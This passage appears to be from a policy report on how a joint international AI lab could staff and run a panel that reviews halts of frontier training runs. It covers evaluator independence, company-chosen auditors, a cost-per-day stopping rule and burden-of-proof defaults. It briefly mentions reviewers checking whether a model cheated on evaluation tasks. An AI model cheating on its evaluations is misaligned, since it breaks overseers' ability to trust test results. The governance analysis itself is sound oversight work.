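### When a standing panel reviews its own work

JECFA is much like the standing panel that a joint lab might create. Its members had already studied the hormones, so they could have answered questions about them quickly but should not have judged the dispute.

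Suppose a joint lab's panel approved the scoring method for A's test before the halt. If B then complains that A did not follow the method, the panel can judge the complaint fairly, since ruling for B would not mean admitting a mistake. But if B complains that the method itself is faulty, every panelist who approved it has the same problem as Boisseau and Boobis, and with a single standing panel that could be every member.

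The same difficulty would arise after day 7 if the panelists stayed on for the fuller review. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee revised its own finding on the AstraZeneca vaccine, but it had new reports of clots to justify the change. Panelists who had simply misread a log would find it harder to change their minds. At least one newcomer should join them for the fuller review and check the reasoning behind the first ruling.

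A joint lab could avoid most of these conflicts by having its permanent staff explain the scoring method and other people judge it. The staff would tell the panel how they had chosen the method and what earlier checkpoints had scored, and both A and B could question them. Three panelists who had not worked on the method would then decide whether it was sound. The panelists would know less than the staff and might trust them too much, so B should be able to suggest a question or a rerun that the staff had not thought of.

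### Rules on citizenship and disclosure

The WTO restricts the use of officials and citizens of the disputing countries as experts in expert review groups, but no panel has ever set up such a group. For individual experts, the WTO's general rules of conduct require independence and disclosure of anything that might raise doubts about it. Disclosing a tie does not automatically disqualify an expert.

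The hormones panel used its discretion over the other candidates fairly well. It asked them whether they had worked for, advised or taken money from the relevant industries or regulators. It excluded people with close links to drug companies, public advocacy or the officials who set policy on the six hormones. It did not exclude every government employee, since a scientist at a public university might have no role in that policy.

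Nationality would have been a poor guide in that dispute. The European Communities did not want Boisseau, even though he had testified before the parliament of one of their member countries.

If the United States and China were the two sides of a joint lab, a ban on their citizens would also exclude a large share of the people who have ever worked on a frontier training run. In a lab with seven member countries, a ban on citizens of A and B would leave five countries to choose from, but some of those might be close allies of A. A better rule would exclude officials of any member government and allow no more than one citizen from each side.

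Security clearances also give governments leverage over panelists. Revoking a clearance can end a panelist's career in the field, even if the panelist has never worked for that government. The charter should bar member governments from withdrawing a panelist's clearance during a case unless the outside official who appoints the panel agrees that there is a real security reason.

The Montreal Protocol's panels try to manage conflicts of interest more than to exclude people who have them. Governments nominate the experts, who must follow a code of conduct and make annual disclosures. This works tolerably well for a panel that advises all the parties at once, because few of its reports decide a dispute between two of them. It would offer less protection in a contested halt. Member B would learn from the annual disclosures that a panelist used to work for A's government, but would still have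 to accept that panelist's vote.

Critics, including Gareau (2010), have long worried about industry's influence on ozone policy. Defenders of industry experts usually argue that people who make and use the chemicals know which substitutes work. The hormones panel defended JECFA's members similarly. This is a good reason to hear from such experts, but they can give evidence without voting.

### Who is left to review an AI company?

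Independent experts are unusually scarce in AI. In a 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill to create independent oversight of AI labs, the author acknowledged that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The author hoped the law would create a market for outside verification and attract engineers and auditors to it. That would take years, and a joint lab might need its first panel sooner.

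The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a company's own teams know their systems deeply, and thinks outside assessors should supplement their work, not replace it. Outsiders can contribute independent methods, a fresh view and specialised knowledge, especially in classified areas where a company may lack the necessary data. A joint lab should likewise use its engineers as witnesses who know the training run but have an obvious interest in continuing it.

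People who have left the companies are not entirely outsiders either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI models. He described people moving back and forth between such organisations and the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the organisations also grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into AI safety.

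These ties could bias a panel in either direction. A former OpenAI employee might be too lenient with AI developers, while a researcher paid by donors worried about human extinction might be too ready to uphold a halt. Such ties are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that any particular evaluation was wrong. Excluding everyone with either background would leave a very short roster.

### Auditors by 31 December

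Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI are now choosing their own reviewers. In September 2026 the six companies signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the industry to regulate itself. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step in many ways but one that left other questions unanswered.

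On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance. The published commitment is only to hire an auditor, so each company can apparently choose its own.

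Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how difficult it is to make a reviewer independent of the lab. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm as an embedded evaluator, a reviewer who works inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation, though it said that money from a common pool or from governments would be better.

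The same day, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, because it is a large customer with a commercial relationship to protect. The test that Anthropic published in October requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might still pass that test, because a large customer can survive without its supplier.

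By October Anthropic had also chosen an evaluator with fewer commercial ties. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

A week later, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Just Security, the law and policy site that published the article, summarised it as a call for a more effective and transparent system of evaluation. Anthropic has apparently not replied, but it had already explained its approach in its October update. It cannot publish everything because some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the material and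 report their conclusions. This is a good argument for using outside reviewers, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought they were credible choices but wrote that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A company can therefore pick a good reviewer and still limit what the reviewer finds. It can also turn a reviewer away, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit a model to Britain's AI safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

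METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that there are few suitable reviewers. In a joint lab, a panelist from an organisation like METR might have to judge a test that colleagues had used at another company, which would again raise the problem of whether reviewers can be independent of earlier conclusions.

The evaluators have written their own rules on conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found gaps in them. He argued that the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also pointed out that a company can influence an evaluation because the evaluator hopes to get access to its next model. In his invented example, a company offers the person evaluating it four times his salary.

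A joint lab could solve the problem of future access by giving the panel a permanent right to the lab's records. Job offers would be harder to control because any AI company could make one.

### Is capture worse than partisan selection?

A standing panel would be vulnerable to capture, in which reviewers gradually come to share the outlook of the people they review. Its members might spend years talking to the same engineers, relying on their explanations and perhaps hoping for a job at the lab. Most of those engineers would want their training runs to finish, so a captured panel would probably be too quick to reject halts. Governments could also capture the panel if the same officials decided every year whether to renew its members and budget.

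Ad hoc panelists have less time to form friendships, but the disputing sides already know what ruling they want from them. Member A would look for someone who had already written that the alleged ability was dangerous, and B for someone who had called such fears exaggerated. If each side chose one panelist, their biases might cancel out, and the third panelist would in effect decide the case alone. If each side could instead veto candidates, there might be nobody left. In the hormones dispute, vetoes would have reduced 35 candidates to one.

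Capture is probably the worse danger for a lab that expects frequent disputes, because it would bias successive rulings in the same direction, and outsiders might not notice for years. Partisan selection is easier to see, and a neutral appointing authority can prevent much of it. But a lab that expected one dispute a decade would have little reason to worry about friendships between panelists and engineers, who would rarely meet. A roster drawn up in advance would help in either case, because A could not yet tell whether it would want strict or lenient reviewers.

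### Terms, draws, money and recusal

Fixed terms help only if they can't be renewed. Terms on the ozone panels and the EU's scientific panel are renewable, so an expert who wants to stay has a reason to please whoever decides on renewals. A single term of about six years would remove that incentive. The lab's permanent staff could preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when panelists leave. Panelists should also agree not to work for the lab or a member government for a year or two afterwards. Given what AI companies pay, the lab would probably have to compensate them for this.

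Drawing panels at random from a roster would keep A from timing its halt to suit a friendly panel, since A would not know who would judge it. But a biased roster could still produce a biased panel. If 10 of the 30 experts on a roster quietly favoured A, they would hold a majority on about 25 percent of three-person panels and 19 percent of five-person panels. If half the roster favoured A, they would hold a majority 50 percent of the time with either size. The members should therefore nominate equal numbers of experts, and scientific academies outside the member states could fill some of the places.

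Pooled funding would suit a joint lab better than a private company, because the members already share the lab's costs. Pooling would also keep any one member from funding the panel alone. But a government that contributed half the money could still threaten to withhold it after a ruling it disliked. The members could prevent this by paying several years of the panel's budget in advance. They should not let the lab's managers control the money, for the same reason that Anthropic should not be the one paying Accenture.

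Recusal, in which a panelist with a conflict steps aside, works well only if enough people can step in. A standing panel of five might lose a citizen of A, a citizen of B and someone who had approved the disputed test, leaving two. A roster of thirty could easily replace them. The official who appoints the panel should decide recusals, since panelists may be too generous to themselves or their colleagues. Boisseau's one-sentence disclosure illustrates why disclosure forms should ask panelists for facts, such as past employers, job offers, sources of funding and tests they have designed or approved.

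Members A and B should have to raise any objection within the first day, based on forms already on file. A conflict that a panelist hid might still come to light after the ruling. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body doubted that anyone could separate the two experts' testimony from the rest of the panel's analysis. If each panelist on a halt recorded a separate finding with reasons, the members could discard one tainted vote and keep the other two, as long as those two agreed.

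## How should a panel weigh another day's delay against a wrong ruling?

A panel should keep reviewing a halt as long as another day of review is likely to save more, by reducing the chance of a wrong ruling, than the delay costs. At late-2026 rental prices, leaving 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips idle costs about $22 million a day. A week's review at that price makes sense if a wrong ruling could cost billions of dollars, but much less sense if the dispute is minor.

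### What a halted run costs

The cost of idle chips is the easiest to estimate, because companies rent chips out by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $3.92 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, and $9.32 for the newer B300. Customers who reserve chips in advance pay less, with a median of $5.02 for the B300. List prices for the same model also vary widely between providers. On 5 November, they ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour for the H200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 higher, at $10.85, and the H100 lower, at $2.95. Any estimate of a halt's cost could therefore be wrong by a third or more.

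The total also depends on the size of the lab. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that a current frontier run takes roughly one American data centre, and discusses data centres that draw a gigawatt of power. On the rough assumption that each chip needs about two kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt would run half a million chips, so the figure of 100,000 used below is conservative.

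A joint lab that owned its chips would pay no rent while they sat idle for a week, but it would lose a week of their useful life. Its chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's supply, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The price of renting similar chips for a week is a fair measure of the loss.

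Staff cost much less. Assuming 500 people worked on the run at $1 million a year each, their time would cost $1.4 million a day, and most of them could do other work during the halt.

The harm from lost time is harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It expects developers to reach this limit around 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model behind the limit, though it found that the lengths of past runs were consistent with most versions of that model. A week's halt would add less than 3 percent to a nine-month run and about 8 percent to a three-month one.

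A paused run also loses value as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a competitor who started a week later would need roughly 2 percent less computing for the same result, and one who started a year later would need about two-thirds less.

### What makes a halt cheaper

Resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, preserves most of the work. The lab would lose the training done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart the machines. Assuming that loss totals a day, every halt would set training back a day, even if the panel dismissed it within the hour. When the suspected danger is not immediate, Member A should be able to request a review without stopping the run.

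During a halt, a lab could also use the chips for experiments it had planned to run later. Epoch AI reasons that companies which can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, though its data on three companies were inconclusive. If its reasoning is right, a lab at the frontier would have plenty of experiments to run. The lab should keep a queue of them prepared so that they are ready when a halt begins.

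Renting the chips to outsiders would be harder, because the lab would need customers within a day or two and would have to let strangers use machines that hold secret model weights. A lab awaiting a ruling would also have to be able to take the chips back at short notice, and Sarı found that providers discount the newest chips by about 46 percent on those terms. At that discount, renting out 100,000 B300s would reduce the daily loss from $22.4 million to about $10 million.

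Rental demand is also unreliable. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden glut. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX's rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had fallen from $15.50 to about $11. A glut makes a halt cheaper because the lost computing is worth less. But it also makes the idle chips harder to rent out, so using them for experiments is the safer plan.

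### The stopping rule

The expected loss from error is the chance of a wrong ruling multiplied by what that ruling would cost. If *p* is the chance of error today, *q* the chance after one more day, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of the day, the panel should continue while

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a halt idles 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, which costs $4.8 million a day, or $33.6 million a week. If a week of review would cut the chance of a wrong ruling from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would reduce the expected cost of error by a tenth of the cost of a wrong ruling. The extra week is therefore worthwhile if a wrong ruling would cost more than $336 million.

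The $2 price is out of date. Sarı's medians for November 2026 give higher thresholds:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost per day | Cost per week | The week pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (original example) | $4.8 million | $33.6 million | $336 million |
| $3.92 (H100, on demand) | $9.4 million | $65.9 million | $659 million |
| $5.02 (B300, reserved) | $12.0 million | $84.3 million | $843 million |
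| $7.99 (B200, on demand) | $19.2 million | $134 million | $1.3 billion |
| $9.32 (B300, on demand) | $22.4 million | $157 million | $1.6 billion |

A panel that looked only at the weekly total could wait too long to rule. Suppose the chance of error fell by 4 percentage points on day 1, then by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points on the following days, for the same total of ten points. At the original $2 price, with an error costing $336 million, day 3 would be worth about $5 million, slightly more than it cost. Day 4 would be worth only $3.4 million, less than it cost, so the panel should rule at the end of day 3. Day 7 would be worth its cost only if an error cost more than $1.6 billion.

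Evidence does not always arrive steadily. METR's investigators at OpenAI received most of the relevant records only on their last visit. A panel that looked only one day ahead might rule just before the important files arrived. The panel should instead compare ruling now with ruling on each later date. If the training logs will arrive in three days and cut the chance of error by 6 percentage points, waiting costs $14.4 million in the $2 example and saves $20.2 million, even though the panel learns nothing on the first two days.

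Some questions stay uncertain however long the reviewers work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. If a panel reaches that point on day 4, it should report that it cannot tell, because three more days of reading will not help.

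The example's biggest weakness is that its error rates are invented. No panel has ruled on a halt, so nobody knows whether a panel would be wrong 20 percent of the time or 2 percent. A joint lab could roughly estimate the rates by giving its panel practice cases with faults planted in the tests and counting how many of the faults it found after one day, three days and seven. The results would probably overstate the panel's accuracy, because real faults can be stranger than the ones colleagues think to plant.

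### Two kinds of wrong ruling

Restarting a dangerous run could be far worse than keeping a harmless one stopped, so it is unrealistic to treat the two errors as equally costly. Suppose the first mistake would cost $10 billion and the second $500 million. The panel would then minimise expected loss by upholding the halt whenever it thought the chance of danger was above about 5 percent.

A panel should extend its review by another day only if that day might change the ruling. If the panel puts the chance of danger at 60 percent on day 3, and no test it could run that week would bring the figure below 5 percent, it should uphold the halt at once.

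Governments should set the dollar costs of a day's delay and of a wrong ruling before any dispute arises. Otherwise, members will choose estimates that support the ruling they want, and their figures for a mistake could range from almost nothing to trillions.

### If the error could be a catastrophe

When an error might cost $1 trillion, the panel should almost never stop gathering evidence and rule, according to the stopping rule. Another day of delay costing $22.4 million is justified if it reduces the chance of error by one in 45,000, a change too small for any panel to measure. Taken literally, the rule would keep the training run halted forever while the experts looked for slightly better evidence.

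A possible catastrophe lowers the chance of danger needed to justify upholding the halt. If wrongly lifting the halt would cost $1 trillion and wrongly upholding it would cost $500 million, that threshold is about one in 2,000. A week of tests couldn't show that the chance of danger is below that, so the panel might as well uphold the halt on day 1.

That would let Member A win any dispute by claiming that a catastrophe was possible. The charter should therefore require A to name a dangerous ability from a list the members agreed on beforehand, and to produce a test result that supports the claim. If the test is worthless, the panel should not uphold the halt just because the claimed disaster is large. This will sometimes mean restarting a dangerous run, when A's suspicion was right but its test was bad and the panel's own test did not find the ability.

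Restarting a run in steps also helps. Letting a model train for three more days, in isolation and with a new test at the end, carries less risk than letting it finish and go on sale. The panel would be ruling only on those three days, and the smaller risk is easier to weigh against another day's delay. This works only for dangers that the test can detect and the isolation can contain.

### If a rival is close behind

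AI progress is fast enough to make a long review obsolete. One measure of it is a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

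During a nine-month review, as long as Canada waited for an answer about its strawberry nursery, the time horizon of the best models would double 2.5 times. They would be able to do tasks more than five times as long as when the review began, and the panel would be ruling on an obsolete model. Even the WTO's six-month limit would allow 1.7 doublings. In seven days, the time horizon would grow by only 4 or 5 percent. These figures come mostly from software tasks, and a longer time horizon does not make a model proportionately more dangerous, but they give a reasonable sense of how quickly a finding goes out of date.

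How much a week's halt matters depends on the lab's lead over its nearest rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found a similar gap in October 2026 between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones, at least in cyber abilities. A seven-day halt would use up about 3 percent of a seven-month lead, but a third of a three-week lead.

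Members could add the value of the lost lead to the daily cost of delay. If they valued a month's lead at $1 billion, for illustration, each day's delay would cost another $33 million, more than the daily cost of the idle B300s. A week's delay that cut the chance of error by ten percentage points would then be worthwhile only if an error would cost at least $3.9 billion, up from $1.6 billion without the lost lead.

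A close rival also reduces the benefit of a correct halt. If the rival will build an equally dangerous model three weeks later and does not intend to stop, the halt may postpone the danger by only three weeks. Member B could fairly use this argument against a long review. It is a much weaker argument for restarting a run that the panel believes is dangerous, because two dangerous models are worse than one, and the panel's finding might persuade the rival to test its own model.

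B would have an incentive to exaggerate how close the rival was, and A to deny that it was close. The members should agree on an outside estimate of the gap every few months and use the latest one in any dispute. The gap can change quickly. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay the next model from the Chinese company Z.AI until 2027.

### What if the panel cannot tell?

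A panel with a deadline needs a default rule for cases in which the evidence is still unclear when time runs out. It also has to decide who bears the burden of proof and how far to defer to A's judgement (the standard of review). Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and gives somebody an opportunity for abuse.

| Rule | Mistake it makes more likely | Abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The halt continues until the panel rules | Keeping a harmless run stopped | A drags out the review |
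| The halt ends at the deadline | Restarting a dangerous run | B or the lab's staff hold back records until time runs out |
| A must prove the danger | Restarting a dangerous run that crude tests cannot expose | B disputes every detail and offers no evidence |
| B must prove the run is safe | Keeping a harmless run stopped, since no short test can prove safety | A halts the run on thin evidence |
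| The panel asks only whether A's decision was reasonable | Keeping a harmless run stopped | A commissions a plausible report to justify a halt it already wanted |
| The panel judges the evidence afresh | Either, depending on the panel's own errors | B challenges every halt in the hope that the panel will disagree with A |

These rules should not all favour the same side. If the halt continued by default, B had to prove safety and the panel deferred to A, no member could ever overturn a halt. If all three rules favoured B, a halt would rarely last beyond the deadline, and A might reasonably see no point in warning its partners.

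The WTO's avocado panel was fairly deferential to Costa Rica, which suits a government setting rules for its own territory. But a halt by A also stops the other members' work, so A has a weaker claim to deference, especially on arithmetic such as how many attacks succeeded. The panel should judge the scoring entirely for itself. It could defer somewhat to A on whether a properly scored result was alarming enough to justify a pause.

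A should probably have to meet a higher standard of evidence the longer the halt lasts. On day 0 it should need only a reasonable suspicion, because requiring proof before a halt would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. By day 7 it should have to show that its test was basically sound. For the halt to last longer than a month, the panel itself should have to conclude that the model probably had the dangerous ability. Similarly, police in many countries can arrest someone on suspicion, but a court needs much stronger evidence to imprison them.

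For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the members might reasonably set the final requirement lower and keep the run stopped if the panel found a substantial chance that the model had the ability. They should list those dangers in the charter, because A would soon extend the category to everything if it could define the category itself.

The default should also depend on who caused the delay. If the lab failed to deliver its logs, the deadline should be extended by the same number of days and the halt should continue. If A failed to deliver the transcripts of its own test, the halt should end at the original deadline. Neither side could then gain by stalling, but the panel would have to decide quickly who was to blame.

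A could still let one halt expire and order another the next morning, so the charter should forbid a second halt based on the same evidence and let the panel dismiss a repeat within a day.

After a failed halt, it would be better to charge A for the idle chips only if it had hidden evidence or known that the test was faulty. A week of idle B300s would cost $157 million. If A always had to pay, a large government could afford that and might consider it a fair price for delaying a competitor, while a small one might keep quiet about a real danger to avoid the bill. All the members should share the cost of an honest mistake, because they would all share the harm if nobody dared to stop a dangerous run.

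### A quick ruling and a fuller one

With a two-stage procedure, the members would not have to choose a single length of review for every dispute. The panel would issue a provisional ruling by day 7 and, if either member asked, a full ruling by day 28. In the provisional ruling, the panel would decide only whether the evidence so far justifies keeping the run stopped for three more weeks. European regulators did something similar with the AstraZeneca vaccine.

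The saving comes from disputes that end early. Halting 100,000 B300s for a 28-day review would cost $626 million in idle chips. If seven in ten disputes ended on day 7 and the rest took the full 28 days, the average would fall to about 13 days and $298 million, though the seven-in-ten share is only a guess.

The provisional ruling could uphold the halt, lift it, or let the run resume under conditions. The conditions might include cutting the model off from the internet, repeating the disputed test every few days and keeping the halted checkpoint untouched. Resuming under conditions would be a sensible option when the panel had found A's test faulty but had not yet finished a better one.

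A wrong provisional ruling could waste 21 days of computing, at a cost of $470 million, whichever way it went. If the panel wrongly lifted the halt and the full review then found the danger real, the lab might have to discard the 21 days of training and return to the old checkpoint. If the panel wrongly upheld the halt, the training run would lose the same 21 days, but the lab could use the chips for experiments, so this mistake would probably waste less. That is a modest argument for keeping the run stopped when the evidence on day 7 is evenly balanced, though competition from a close rival could outweigh it.

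Ruling in two stages would also create problems. Members might treat the provisional ruling as final, or spend the three weeks before the full ruling lobbying the panelists. B might agree to the halt on day 7 because it expected to win on day 28, then find that the panel had no new evidence to consider after day 10. The panel should be free to issue its full ruling early, and its provisional ruling should state what evidence would change the outcome.

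### Three panels, day by day

The dispute over A's test could go to a standing panel with its own staff, to an ad hoc panel, or to a small permanent core that has technical staff and adds cleared specialists from a roster.

In the table, "documented" means a real body took about that long in a different setting, and "assumed" means nobody has shown it can be done.

| Step | Standing panel | Ad hoc panel | Standing core with roster specialists |
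|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists in place | Day 0 (assumed) | Day 1 if an outsider appoints them (documented in Stockholm arbitrations); day 41 or later if the members must agree (documented in trade disputes) | Core on day 0 (assumed); specialists on day 1 (documented in Stockholm) |
| Nearly all records in hand | Day 0, copied automatically during the run (assumed) | Day 18 (documented at OpenAI) | Day 0, copied automatically (assumed) |
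| Scoring checked | Day 2 (assumed) | Day 20 (assumed) | Day 2 (assumed) |
| Test repeated | Day 5 (assumed) | Day 8 to 15, or later (documented at METR) | Day 5 (assumed) |
| Provisional ruling | Day 7, later if it lacks a specialist (assumed) | About day 22 (documented at OpenAI, from METR's revised draft) | Day 7 (assumed) |

The ad hoc column has the most documented entries because outsiders have investigated AI companies at short notice, while no standing panel has reviewed a halt. The table therefore compares the actual record of ad hoc reviewers with a hypothetical best case for a standing panel. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered more than one test, so an ad hoc panel might check a simple scoring complaint faster than the table suggests. It would be slower if its members lacked security clearances.

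The time needed to repeat the test is the most doubtful assumption in the other two columns. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts at its tasks, six for each task. The attempts could in theory be finished in about a day, but the whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. A permanent staff could do much of the setup before any dispute, and a single disputed test would be smaller than METR's full set. Five days is plausible, but a lab should have the staff show in a drill that they can meet that deadline before writing it into a charter.

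With a standing core and roster specialists, the week might begin with A giving notice and handing over its test on day 0. The core's staff would confirm that they have the same checkpoint and start repeating the test on it, on two earlier checkpoints and on a model already on sale. On day 1, an outside official would pick two cybersecurity specialists from the roster, after A and B have had a few hours to object.

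Suppose A reported 40 successful attacks, and by the end of day 2 the panel has checked the scoring and counts 28. B was right that the scoring was wrong, but 28 successes might still be alarming, so the dispute continues. On day 3 the specialists read the 28 transcripts and find that several attacks depended on a password accidentally left in the test. The staff remove it and start again. An ad hoc panel would probably still be waiting for half the transcripts at this stage.

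On day 5 the corrected test shows 11 successes, compared with two for the earlier checkpoints and nine for the model on sale. On day 6 A and B comment on a draft, and the panel considers whether another week would be worthwhile. On day 7 it rules that A's test was faulty, that the model has some of the ability A feared, and that it is only slightly better at these attacks than the model anyone can buy. The governments no longer have to argue about the score, but they still have to decide whether to resume the run.

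A standing panel without outside specialists could have kept the same timetable but might have missed the password. An ad hoc panel ruling on day 22 would have kept the chips idle for 15 more days, which at $22.4 million a day comes to about $336 million. A permanent staff of 20 at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, less than one idle day, so even a lab that expected one dispute in ten years would save money by employing them. At the old price of $2 per chip-hour, the 15 days would cost $72 million, and employing the staff would save money only if disputes came at least every three or four years.
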